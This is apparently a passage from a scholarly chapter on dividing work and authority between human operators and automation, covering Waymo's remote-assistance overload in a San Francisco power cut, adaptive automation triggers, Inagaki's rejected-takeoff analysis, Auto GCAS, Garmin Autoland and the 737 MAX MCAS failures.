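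Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the others someone had to retrieve it. Some cars stopped more than once, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported the number of stops as the number of cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo points out that the count includes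 stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those in heavy traffic.

The city's records show trouble earlier than Waymo's account does. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the emergency services as well, describes a Waymo car blocking traffic when firefighters arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 pm. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its staff recorded only some of the incidents and that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

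The cars mostly coped with the dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

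### How one cause overloads the remote staff

An example with invented request rates and answering time shows how this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and an assistant takes one minute to answer each request. The cars send 400 requests an hour and 20 assistants can answer 1,200, so almost no request has to wait. The ratio of assistants to cars is realistic, since Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000.

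If the lights go out and each car asks for help after every 15 minutes of driving, the cars at first send 3,200 requests an hour and the queue grows by 33 cars a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the moving cars send 1,200 an hour. At four requests an hour each, that is 300 cars. The other 500 are standing still, and each waits 25 minutes for an answer (500 ÷ 1,200 of an hour).

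| Situation | Requests per hour if no car waits | Answers possible per hour | Cars standing still | Time until answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 assistants | 400 | 1,200 | About 7 | 1 minute |
| Power cut, 20 assistants | 3,200 | 1,200 | 500 | 25 minutes |
| Power cut, 40 assistants | 3,200 | 2,400 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Power cut, 20 assistants, each car asks once an hour | 800 | 1,200 | About 13 | About 1 minute |

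Engineers who tested one car at a time would see it occasionally send a request for help and get help within a minute. This arrangement works because cars normally send requests at different times. A power cut makes them send requests at the same time, just as ice can make three independent gauges fail together.

Fifty-four assistants could answer every request in the example, but on an ordinary day they would be busy only about 12% of the time. Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Reuters that regulators should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Companies could share such a reserve between cities, since a power cut rarely affects several at once.

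The last row of the table is closer to what Waymo did. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context at dark signals and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. Both changes assess conditions across the whole fleet, whereas each car previously assessed only its own intersection. How safe it is to ask less often depends on how often the assistants would have told a car to wait.

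The power cut also affected Waymo's fallback. Waymo had started sending cars back to their depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. Some stalled cars blocked others. Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. One of Waymo's managers told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the company let passengers finish their trips. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm.

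San Francisco's agencies have asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. The operational design domain could also include a limit tied to fleet size. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark intersections, but the size of the fleet left hundreds of them waiting for the same few people to respond.

### Triggers for a whole fleet

Waymo has since begun to pause service before its cars meet flooding. In November 2026 it paused its San Francisco service after flooding left some cars stuck in intersections. Five days later, Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reported another pause ahead of forecast storms. A pause based on a forecast does not require any car to recognise deep water or any assistant to answer a request. It also removes cars from streets that would have stayed dry, so a false alarm leaves a whole city without service.

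A regulator can change the domain too. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active work zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Ynet reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can recognise work zones, closures and emergency vehicles. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other US markets, but it may still test there with a person in the driver's seat.

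Remote assistants could not have replaced a person in the car. In an interview for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said the delay in remote help was a particular difficulty at 70 miles an hour. At that speed, a car covers about 31 metres a second. Waymo gives the median one-way delay of its connection as 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 to those abroad, during which the car would travel 5 to 8 metres. Most of the delay would come from the assistant. If an assistant needed ten seconds to understand the scene, the car would travel more than 300 metres in that time.

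## Changing the division when the operator is overloaded or underloaded

An operator can get worse at a job while the machine and its surroundings stay the same. An air traffic controller who copes easily with ten aircraft may start to miss things at twenty, and after two quiet hours may miss things at three. Designers can have the system also measure the operator's condition and move work to the machine or back to the operator accordingly. Inagaki traces the idea to Rouse, who proposed in 1977 that a system should keep the operator's workload near an optimal level from moment to moment.

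### How the loop works

The system repeatedly estimates the operator's workload and compares it with a range that designers have chosen. If the estimate rises above the range, the machine takes over a task. If it falls below, the operator gets a task back. Johnson (2025) calls automation adaptive when triggers like these shift control, and adaptable when people start the change themselves.

Designers also choose what to move between the operator and the automation. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy progress report, lists three options: moving a whole task, moving part of one, or changing its form, for example by letting a pilot speak a command instead of entering it by hand. The report suggests automating the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots tend to do the others anyway.

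Returning work to an underloaded operator matters as much as relieving an overloaded one. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which automation monitored the engines during a simulated flight. People detected more errors when the system used a performance criterion to briefly hand engine monitoring back to them than when the automation ran continuously. Briefly returning a task may therefore counter the complacency that constant automation produces.

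### Performance as the trigger

The simplest trigger for shifting work to the AI is a drop in the operator's performance on the main task. This help comes late, because overloaded operators can keep that performance high for a while by working harder and neglecting less critical tasks.

The system also has to distinguish good performance from bad. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) argue in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* that it often cannot. A fighter pilot is in the cockpit mainly to respond to unforeseen events, so a large deviation from the planned course could be an error or a sensible reaction.

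Performance on a secondary task can give an earlier warning of overload. As the main task gets harder, people have less attention left for the secondary task, so their performance on it falls first. In a 1999 study by Kaber and Riley, people controlled a simulated process while monitoring a gauge, and the system helped with the main task when they monitored the gauge poorly. Inagaki reports that this help benefited the main task.

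*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) applied the same trigger to a simplified air traffic control task. Forty students searched a radar display through a small movable window and cleared aircraft to land, while also correcting a gauge whenever its pointer left the safe range. The researchers calculated each student's average gauge score in training and its standard deviation. Automation of the main task turned on when the student's score fell one standard deviation below that average and turned off when it rose one standard deviation above it.

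There were five groups of eight. One worked by hand throughout, and each of the others got a different kind of automated help:

- moving the search window
- showing a table of all the aircraft and their properties
- listing the aircraft in order of priority
- issuing the landing clearance once the student had made contact

In the second of two 20-minute trials, students whose automation issued clearances did better than the manual group even when they were working by hand. However, none of the adaptive groups rated their overall workload differently from the manual group. The evidence that the loop achieved its purpose of regulating workload is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helped performance.

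The table of aircraft shows how the loop can go wrong. Students monitored the gauge worse with the table than without it, probably because they spent time studying it. The table added to their load and made them less likely to regain manual control, which they could do only by monitoring the gauge better than average. Before designers let a trigger switch on an aid, they need to check that the aid reduces the load.

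The amount of automation also varied widely between people. It was on for an average of 26% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one student never triggered it. Individual thresholds are meant to deal with such differences. If one person normally scores 95% on the gauge and another 75%, a common threshold of 80% would keep the automation on constantly for the second person and turn it on for the first only after a steep drop in their score.

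Performance on a secondary task can also be a misleading measure of workload. Kaber and colleagues found that students monitored the gauges less well in the second trial and that automation was on for longer. They suggest that the students were tired or had shifted their attention to the main task. If the students had shifted their attention, the system would have treated a change of priorities as a rise in workload.

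Montgomery tried combining the two measures. Seventeen students kept the water levels in two reservoirs within limits while watching gauges and a warning display, and automation could take over the gauges. Overall performance was best when the system considered both the main and secondary tasks in deciding when to take over, and the student decided when to take the gauges back. But this arrangement relied heavily on automation, and in an earlier pilot study Montgomery had seen signs that people tend to leave a task automated once the machine has taken it over.

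### Heart rate, pupils and brain signals

An operator supervising a plant may not touch a control for an hour, so the system has almost no performance to measure. Heart rate and pupil size can still be recorded continuously. Inagaki considers them most informative alongside behavioural measures. For example, reaction time alone does not show whether a slow reaction comes from slow thinking or from a slow response.

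Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's workload during the task, and used the result to trigger assistance. NASA has worked on a loop that adjusts the level of automation to keep the operator engaged, using the electroencephalogram (EEG), a scalp recording of the brain's electrical activity. One test of an EEG loop checked whether the benefit came from the timing of the switches in automation or simply from more frequent switching. People whose own brain signals set the timing tracked a target more accurately and reported less workload than a comparison group whose switches did not follow their own signals.

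Physiological signals can stop responding when workload is highest. In work on adaptive decision aids, Hilburn found that people's pupils were about the same size in heavy traffic whether they had constant automation or none, and suggested a possible ceiling effect. If workload has already widened the pupils as far as it can, a trigger based on pupil size cannot distinguish a busy operator from an overwhelmed one.

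A related 1997 study by Hilburn and colleagues, summarised by Kaber and colleagues, avoided this problem by using traffic as a stand-in for workload. Experienced controllers handled simulated arrivals with an aid that detected conflicts and suggested solutions. Their mental workload rose least when the aid came on only in heavy traffic, rather than always or never. This supports adaptive help for professionals, but the study did not test whether a system can measure their workload.

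Signals also differ between people and between ways of working. *Intuitive interaction flow* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared brain and muscle activity in experts and novices and found different patterns for practised, intuitive behaviour and for deliberate reasoning. The paper presents this finding as groundwork for adaptive systems. The finding suggests that a threshold set on trainees may not suit experienced staff.

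Inagaki notes that sensors can be expensive or react to small, passing changes. Some operators will also object to being monitored at all. An operator who thinks managers will use heart-rate records in an appraisal has a reason to take the sensor off. Designers can reduce this concern by using the data only for the trigger and deleting them afterwards, but they then lose the records needed to check the trigger.

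### Predicting workload with a model

A model can estimate workload before it affects performance. Three kinds appear in the literature.

Queueing models treat the operator as a server and the events that need attention as customers. In Walden and Rouse's 1978 model of a pilot, flying the aircraft was a special queue. When the aircraft drifted far enough from its intended path, the pilot interrupted other work to correct it.

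Suppose alarms arrive at random, two a minute on average, and each takes about 20 seconds to handle. The operator is then busy two-thirds of the time. If handling times vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 seconds. At 2.7 alarms a minute, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 3 minutes. If the machine then takes over one alarm a minute, the average wait falls to about 26 seconds. The system can therefore use a forecast of alarms to shift work to the machine before the operator has made any mistakes.

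**Intent inference** compares the operator's actions with scripts for known procedures. If no script fits, the system looks for a plan that would explain the actions and serve a known goal. It passes any actions it still cannot explain to an error monitor.

According to **multiple-resource theory**, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resources. Listening to a message while following a map is easier than following two maps at once. Engineers have built the theory into simulation software and used it, for example, to study whether three people with automation could do the work of nine on a destroyer's bridge.

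| Model | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Arrival rates and handling times | Operators hurry, postpone or skip work under pressure |
| Intent inference | Scripts for every sensible course of action | A correct but unusual action looks like an error |
| Multiple-resource | The mental demands of each task | Operators change how they do a task |

Morrison gives an example of operators changing how they work. Making a tracking task faster improved people's performance on a separate classification task and did not significantly change their tracking. The researchers think people had adopted a different tracking strategy. A model that added up the demands of the tasks would have predicted worse performance, and a system using that model would have given people help they didn't need.

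### When control switches too often

When automation takes over tracking from a busy pilot, the situation may settle within seconds. The system then hands tracking back, but the effort of resuming it can push the pilot's workload back over the threshold, and automation takes over again. Scallen and colleagues warn that pilots may find such short episodes so distracting that they turn the system off.

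In one study, six pilots tracked a moving target, managed fuel and monitored instruments in a simulator. In nine five-minute trials, tracking alternated between pilot and automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty. The article's summary says that excessively short cycles disrupt performance, but pilots tracked more accurately with 15-second cycles than with 60-second ones.

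Pilots did, however, report more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest cycles, although these differences fell just short of statistical significance. They found the switching moderately distracting, and three of the five who answered in full said they could not track at their best right after taking over.

The length of the manual periods probably explains the better tracking. Each manual period lasted as long as the automated one before it. In the first 15 seconds after taking over, pilots tracked equally well whatever the cycle, and their errors built up later in the longer manual periods. Short cycles may have helped only by relieving pilots sooner. Because every trial included switching, we cannot tell whether cycling was better than leaving tracking with the pilot. The switches also came at regular intervals, so pilots could learn the timing, which they could not do with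 switches triggered by their own workload.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) calls cycling a problematic long-term strategy because of the drawbacks of each handover.

Two remedies limit rapid switching. Hysteresis uses a pair of thresholds, as in the feedwater example. A minimum dwell time stops a task from changing hands again until a set period has passed. Scallen and colleagues recommend such a period, which they call a moratorium.

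The trigger used by Kaber and colleagues had two thresholds and could switch only at the end of a full minute. If a student's scores varied randomly around the training average in a normal distribution, about 16% of minutes would fall beyond each threshold. The system would then switch about three times in 20 minutes even if workload did not change. With a single threshold at the average, it would switch about ten times.

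A wide gap between the thresholds can prevent an operator from ever regaining manual control. For example, a student who averaged 90% in training with a standard deviation of 15 points would need a gauge score of 105% to regain it, but the maximum is 100%.

Montgomery tested another safeguard in a second experiment. One version of the trigger switched as soon as performance crossed a threshold, and the other waited for evidence that performance was continuing to change beyond it. The second version gave better performance without heavy reliance on automation, but slightly worse performance on the secondary task.

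Scallen and colleagues recommend a minimum dwell time for each task separately, but switches can still be frequent when several tasks can move between the operator and the automation. With three tasks and a 60-second minimum for each, the operator could face a switch every 20 seconds. As with the feedwater controllers, the delay should be longer before returning a task to the operator than before taking one over.

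### Scoring both parties during the mission

The triggers described so far measure only the operator, on the assumption that the machine can do the work. A more complete scheme would estimate the current performance of both on the same measure, such as the chance of doing the function correctly over the next few minutes. Suppose an operator is right 99% of the time when rested and 93% when overloaded, and an AI is right 96% of the time. If the function changes hands only when the other party is at least two percentage points better, a margin meant to prevent rapid switching, the operator should do it when rested and the AI should take over under overload. If a sensor fault lowers the AI to 90%, the operator should keep the function even when overloaded, and the system must relieve the operator of some other task.

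*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes that team members, human or machine, keep scoring one another during a mission. They score capability (whether a member can do the function now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and to moral and legal limits). If the most suitable member has a low trust score, the function may go to the next most suitable one.

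Baber and colleagues' evidence is a simulation in which four software agents with different roles explore a maze. The trust score rose and fell during the mission, as the idea requires. But no people took part. Baber and colleagues also assumed the capability scores, and they do not report whether the team did better than it would have with a fixed division of work.

Work should move according to each agent's score for the function in question, because total scores can hide differences in what agents can do. In the maze, the agent that collects tokens and a general-purpose agent both total 9 points, but the general-purpose agent cannot collect tokens, and the collector needs support to help its teammates.

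Scoring during a mission also has a problem that more accurate scores would not fix. Once the operator or the AI loses a function, the system gets no new evidence of how well that party performs it. The party's score therefore cannot recover unless the system occasionally hands the function back when a mistake would do little harm.

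## Who may order the change, the operator or the machine

A trigger can show that work should move between the operator and the machine, but designers still have to decide who may order the move. They can require the operator's consent or let the machine act alone. On Sheridan's scale, consent is required up to level 5, where the machine waits for approval, but not from level 6, where it goes ahead unless the operator objects in time.

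### Why the operator should have the last word

Charles Billings, who researched cockpit automation at NASA, and the cognitive engineer David Woods hold that the operator must remain the final authority over the automation, an approach they call human-centred automation. On this view, only the operator may decide whether and when to transfer a function between human and machine.

One argument for giving the operator this authority is that computers fail, through broken hardware, software errors or bad data. If the computer can reassign work without the operator's approval, the operator has to watch for its mistakes, which adds to the workload that reassignment was meant to reduce. Designers also cannot foresee every event in a system's life. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) gives this as the most obvious reason why systems still have operators, who adapt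 them to events nobody planned for. A machine that can overrule the operator will apply its designers' assumptions even when those assumptions are false.

Inagaki describes such a case from 1994, when an Airbus A330 crashed on a test flight at Toulouse. The autopilot had planned how to level off while both engines were running and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. The crew then cut one engine back to simulate a failure, which left enough power to climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the planned climb, and nothing in that mode limited the angle. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, he could no longer recover the aircraft.

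Another argument for operator authority is that people who must answer for an outcome need the power to change it. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett, quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, says that the human "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". She objects to designs that let the automation act freely but expect a person to notice problems and take over at once, even though people are poor monitors.

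### Why the operator cannot always ask for help

Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, replies that when people most need an aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it. A rule that the operator must start the automation therefore works less well the more the operator needs the automation.

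The operator may also use final authority wrongly. In 2002 two aircraft fitted with the collision avoidance system TCAS collided over southern Germany. The TCAS advice was for one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew advised to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Because TCAS coordinates its advice between aircraft, a crew that disregards it also makes the advice given to the other aircraft unreliable.

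Inagaki concludes that authority should pass between operator and machine according to the situation, an approach he calls situation-adaptive autonomy. It allows the machine to act at level 6 or above when safety requires it. He also proposes a partial reconciliation with Billings and Woods, in which the machine may act without an order in an emergency if the operator has approved life-saving actions beforehand. The operator gives this approval before the flight, when there is time to think, but it covers only the kinds of emergency that the operator and the designers foresaw.

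### The rejected takeoff

Inagaki's best-developed argument concerns an engine alarm during the takeoff run. The pilots have one or two seconds to decide whether to continue or stop. The rule is to stop below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and to continue at or above it. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilots can start braking and still stop on the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can continue with one engine lost and reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway.

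Pilots sometimes make the wrong decision about whether to reject a takeoff. Inagaki's conference paper in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999) cites figures of one rejected takeoff in every 3,000 and one overrun accident or incident in every 1,000 rejections, or about one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilots had rejected the takeoff above V1. Continuing the takeoff, or braking correctly, could have prevented 80% of the accidents.

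His model makes five assumptions:

- The engine alarm may be false.
- The pilot needs time to notice the alarm, analyse the situation and act.
- The pilot may take a true alarm for a false one, or the reverse.
- The pilot may be unable to decide whether the alarm is true. A trusting pilot then assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful one assumes that it is working.
- A wrong or late decision causes a loss that depends on the situation.

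Inagaki then compares the expected loss, given an alarm, when the decision belongs to the automated system, a trusting pilot or a distrustful pilot.

| When the alarm sounds | Expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Lowest for the distrustful pilot; the automated system does no better than the trusting one | Pilot |
| Shortly before V1 | Lower for the distrustful pilot than the trusting one; the automated system's rank varies | Depends on the case |
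| So close to V1 that only the automated system could start braking in time | As above | Depends on the case |
| So close to V1 that neither could | Lowest for the automated system, then the distrustful pilot, then the trusting pilot | Automated system |

Far below V1, the pilot probably decides better than the computer because there is time to recognise a false alarm. In the last row, the engine failed before V1, so the rule seems to call for stopping, but the aircraft will have passed V1 before anyone can brake. A pilot may not realise this in time, but the computer can calculate it and continues the takeoff.

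Close to V1, the computer may therefore only continue the takeoff. Inagaki never lets it abort in the last row, and he writes that no pilot would accept a machine that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to fly.

In the model, a clearer display is also a way to keep the pilot in charge. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. If the display shows "Go" instead, the pilot's expected loss in the last row equals the computer's. But when only the computer could brake in time, a better display does not settle who should decide.

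Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. But according to Inagaki, experiments by the same three researchers showed that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as passing authority between pilot and computer did. An "Abort" message may also be right at one moment and dangerous a second later, and Inagaki and colleagues warn that this may affect people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves.

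Inagaki proves his ordering from assumptions about losses and delays, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions. The proof shows that no fixed rule is best at every speed, but it does not determine the speed at which a particular aircraft should switch.

### How likely lateness has to be

Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) recommends a simple comparison of expected values to find where such a switch might occur. Designers estimate how often each party misses a failure or reacts to a false one, how harmful each outcome would be, and how common failures are. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this method accounts only for accuracy, whereas Inagaki's also accounts for time.

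Suppose a person who decides in time is wrong 1% of the time and the machine is wrong 5% of the time. Every error costs the same, and a late decision counts as an error. If the person is late with probability d, they fail with probability

**d + 0.01(1 − d) = 0.01 + 0.99d**

If a late decision counts as a failure, the operator's chance of failing exceeds the machine's 0.05 when d, the chance of a late decision, is more than 0.0404. The machine should therefore act when d is higher than this, even though it is wrong five times as often as a person who decides in time.

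The threshold can be converted into a speed. If pilots' decision times are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, pilots who have 2.2 seconds to decide will be late 4% of the time. An aircraft gaining 4 knots a second gains about 9 knots in 2.2 seconds. On these invented figures, the pilot should decide until the aircraft is about 9 knots below V1, and the machine should decide after that.

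The threshold is sensitive to what the errors cost:

| Costs | Machine should act once the chance of lateness passes |
|---|---|
| All errors cost the same | 4% |
| A late decision costs ten times as much as a wrong one | 0.4% |
| An error by the machine costs three times as much as one by the person | 14% |

People who disagree about whether the operator or the machine should have authority may agree about the error rates and differ only over how bad it is for a machine to cause an accident that a person would have avoided.

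### Experiments on who starts the automation

Inagaki summarises four laboratory studies from the early 1990s, which mostly gave people several tasks at once, such as tracking a target while managing resources.

Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) compared doing every task by hand, automating the tracking task, and letting people choose whether to automate it. People managed resources more efficiently when they could choose. This shows an advantage over a fixed division of work, but the study did not include a computer that chose when to switch. Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues (1993) compared the two kinds of control and found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation by itself rather than asking for approval.

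Two studies by Harris and colleagues suggest the opposite. In 1993 they found that tired people were less likely to turn on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it. In 1994 they found that when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, people could benefit less from starting the automation themselves than from having the computer start it. These results fit Rouse's argument, since tired or surprised people most need help. All four studies used simplified tasks, so they cannot show how large either effect would be for a trained crew.

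An experiment by Inagaki, Moray and Itoh, which Inagaki describes in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, came closer to plant operation. Thirty computer science students ran a simulated heating plant whose pipes sometimes leaked or broke. A leak required a repair crew, and a break required a shutdown. The computer's warnings were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time. In one mode only the student could act on them, and in the other the computer could also send the crew or shut down the plant on its own.

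Accidents were far more common when only the student could act. For severe faults, letting the computer act also limited water loss better, however reliable its warnings were. But the students did better on small faults, especially with reliable warnings, and Inagaki concludes that people should stay in control to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The result supports giving the machine authority over large, urgent faults and leaving small ones to the operator.

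The experiment also led the researchers to add a level between 6 and 7. At level 6.5 the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, without allowing a veto. The announcement takes little time and keeps the operator from being surprised when the plant changes.

In the tube-rupture simulation described earlier, level 5, which requires the operator's approval, was neither the fastest option nor the one with the least workload. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki could measure workload in several ways, including its peak, average and time above a threshold. One plausible reason level 6 was faster than level 7 is that its veto lets the operator stop a wrong command before anyone has to undo it.

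### Warning the person or acting for them

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a computer that warns a driver with one that acts. In their first case, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. Automatic braking prevents a crash if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. A warning prevents it only if the driver also responds in time.

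Suppose the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 99% of the time, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, of the crashes. Warnings prevent 0.7 times as many, or 66%.

Given the same information, a computer misreads a safe situation equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes by itself. A false warning is annoying, while false braking may cause the car behind to crash into the driver's car. However, a warning has to come early enough for the driver to react. A computer that brakes by itself can wait longer, collect more information and so misread fewer safe situations.

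In the second case, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or block the steering altogether. Blocking prevents the most accidents because the driver cannot override it. But when the computer is wrong, blocking prevents a safe lane change, whereas the driver can push through a stiff wheel.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings, braking and blocking in a driving simulator in 2007 and 2008, with a computer that made no mistakes. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept blocked steering, although blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may be reluctant to accept one that stops them doing what they want.

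That matters for the takeoff, because close to V1 the computer would use its authority to stop the pilot from aborting. This might be unwelcome even if the computer is right.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that could take safety actions without allowing people to intervene. People's trust held up if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was only highly reliable. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation and the automation was right. Designers therefore cannot assume that good decisions alone will earn an operator's trust. The operator also needs to see why the machine acted.

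### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or passed out from the g-forces of a turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA, and the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014.

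Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An older count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and the laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both organisations helped to build the system, but individual cases are hard to dismiss. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system recovered the aircraft without requiring his consent, which he could not have given.

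Auto GCAS takes over only when a crash is very close. In its first save, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep attack dive "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A warning would have had to come earlier. If an aircraft is losing 200 metres of height a second and the pilot needs two seconds to react, the warning has to sound 400 metres higher than an automatic pull-up would start, at a height where an alert pilot may still be diving on purpose.

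Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, requires the system to activate only when necessary. This protects the pilot's authority as well as the mission, since a needless pull-up during an attack could be dangerous. The system may start the manoeuvre without the pilot's permission, but a conscious pilot can override it, according to the trade site Defence Blog.

A count of saves does not show how often the aircraft pulled up when no crash was coming, or whether pilots resented the system. To judge it fully, designers would need the rate of false activations per flying hour and the number of pilots who override it or switch it off. The laboratory reports that the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. This wider adoption is weaker evidence,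 because air forces choose the equipment that pilots have to fly with.

In civil aviation, Garmin's Autoland takes full control of a light aircraft when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, flies to a nearby airport and lands. A passenger or pilot can also switch it on. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver. Controllers could not reach its two pilots, and Autoland landed the plane.

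SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the aircraft's owner as saying that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned. They apparently could have taken over but let the machine continue. One success in one attempt is encouraging, but at 95% confidence it rules out only success rates below 5%, so most of the case for Autoland has to come from its certification tests.

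### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737. When the angle-of-attack sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without the pilots' approval and did not alert them.

The crashes of a Lion Air 737 MAX off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX near Addis Ababa in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, the single sensor that MCAS relied on gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter it with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS started again about five seconds after they let go.

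The pilots formally had final authority, since they could cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but to use it they had to work out which system was at fault while several alarms sounded. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Rouse's argument therefore applies to overriding a machine as well as to asking for its help, because a crew fighting the automation has little attention left to work out how to stop it.

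MCAS also did not fit the conditions under which Inagaki would give authority to a machine. The crews were conscious and flying normally when it intervened, and no danger required a response faster than theirs. The danger MCAS was meant to address was rare in airline service. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in ten million needed such a correction and the sensor gave a false high reading on one flight in a million. Ten out of every eleven activations would then be wrong, even if the software worked perfectly.

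Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS still starts without the pilots' permission, but it can now act only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

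## Handing control back to a person

A person needs time to take over a function from a machine, whoever orders the change. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* that the handover can take longer than doing the work without automation, because the person has to understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it.

### The time budget

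A transfer of control from machine to person has six steps:

1. The system detects that it is approaching a limit.
2. It alerts the person.
3. The person turns from whatever they were doing and works out what is going on, which psychologists call regaining situation awareness.
4. The person decides what to do.
5. The person acts.
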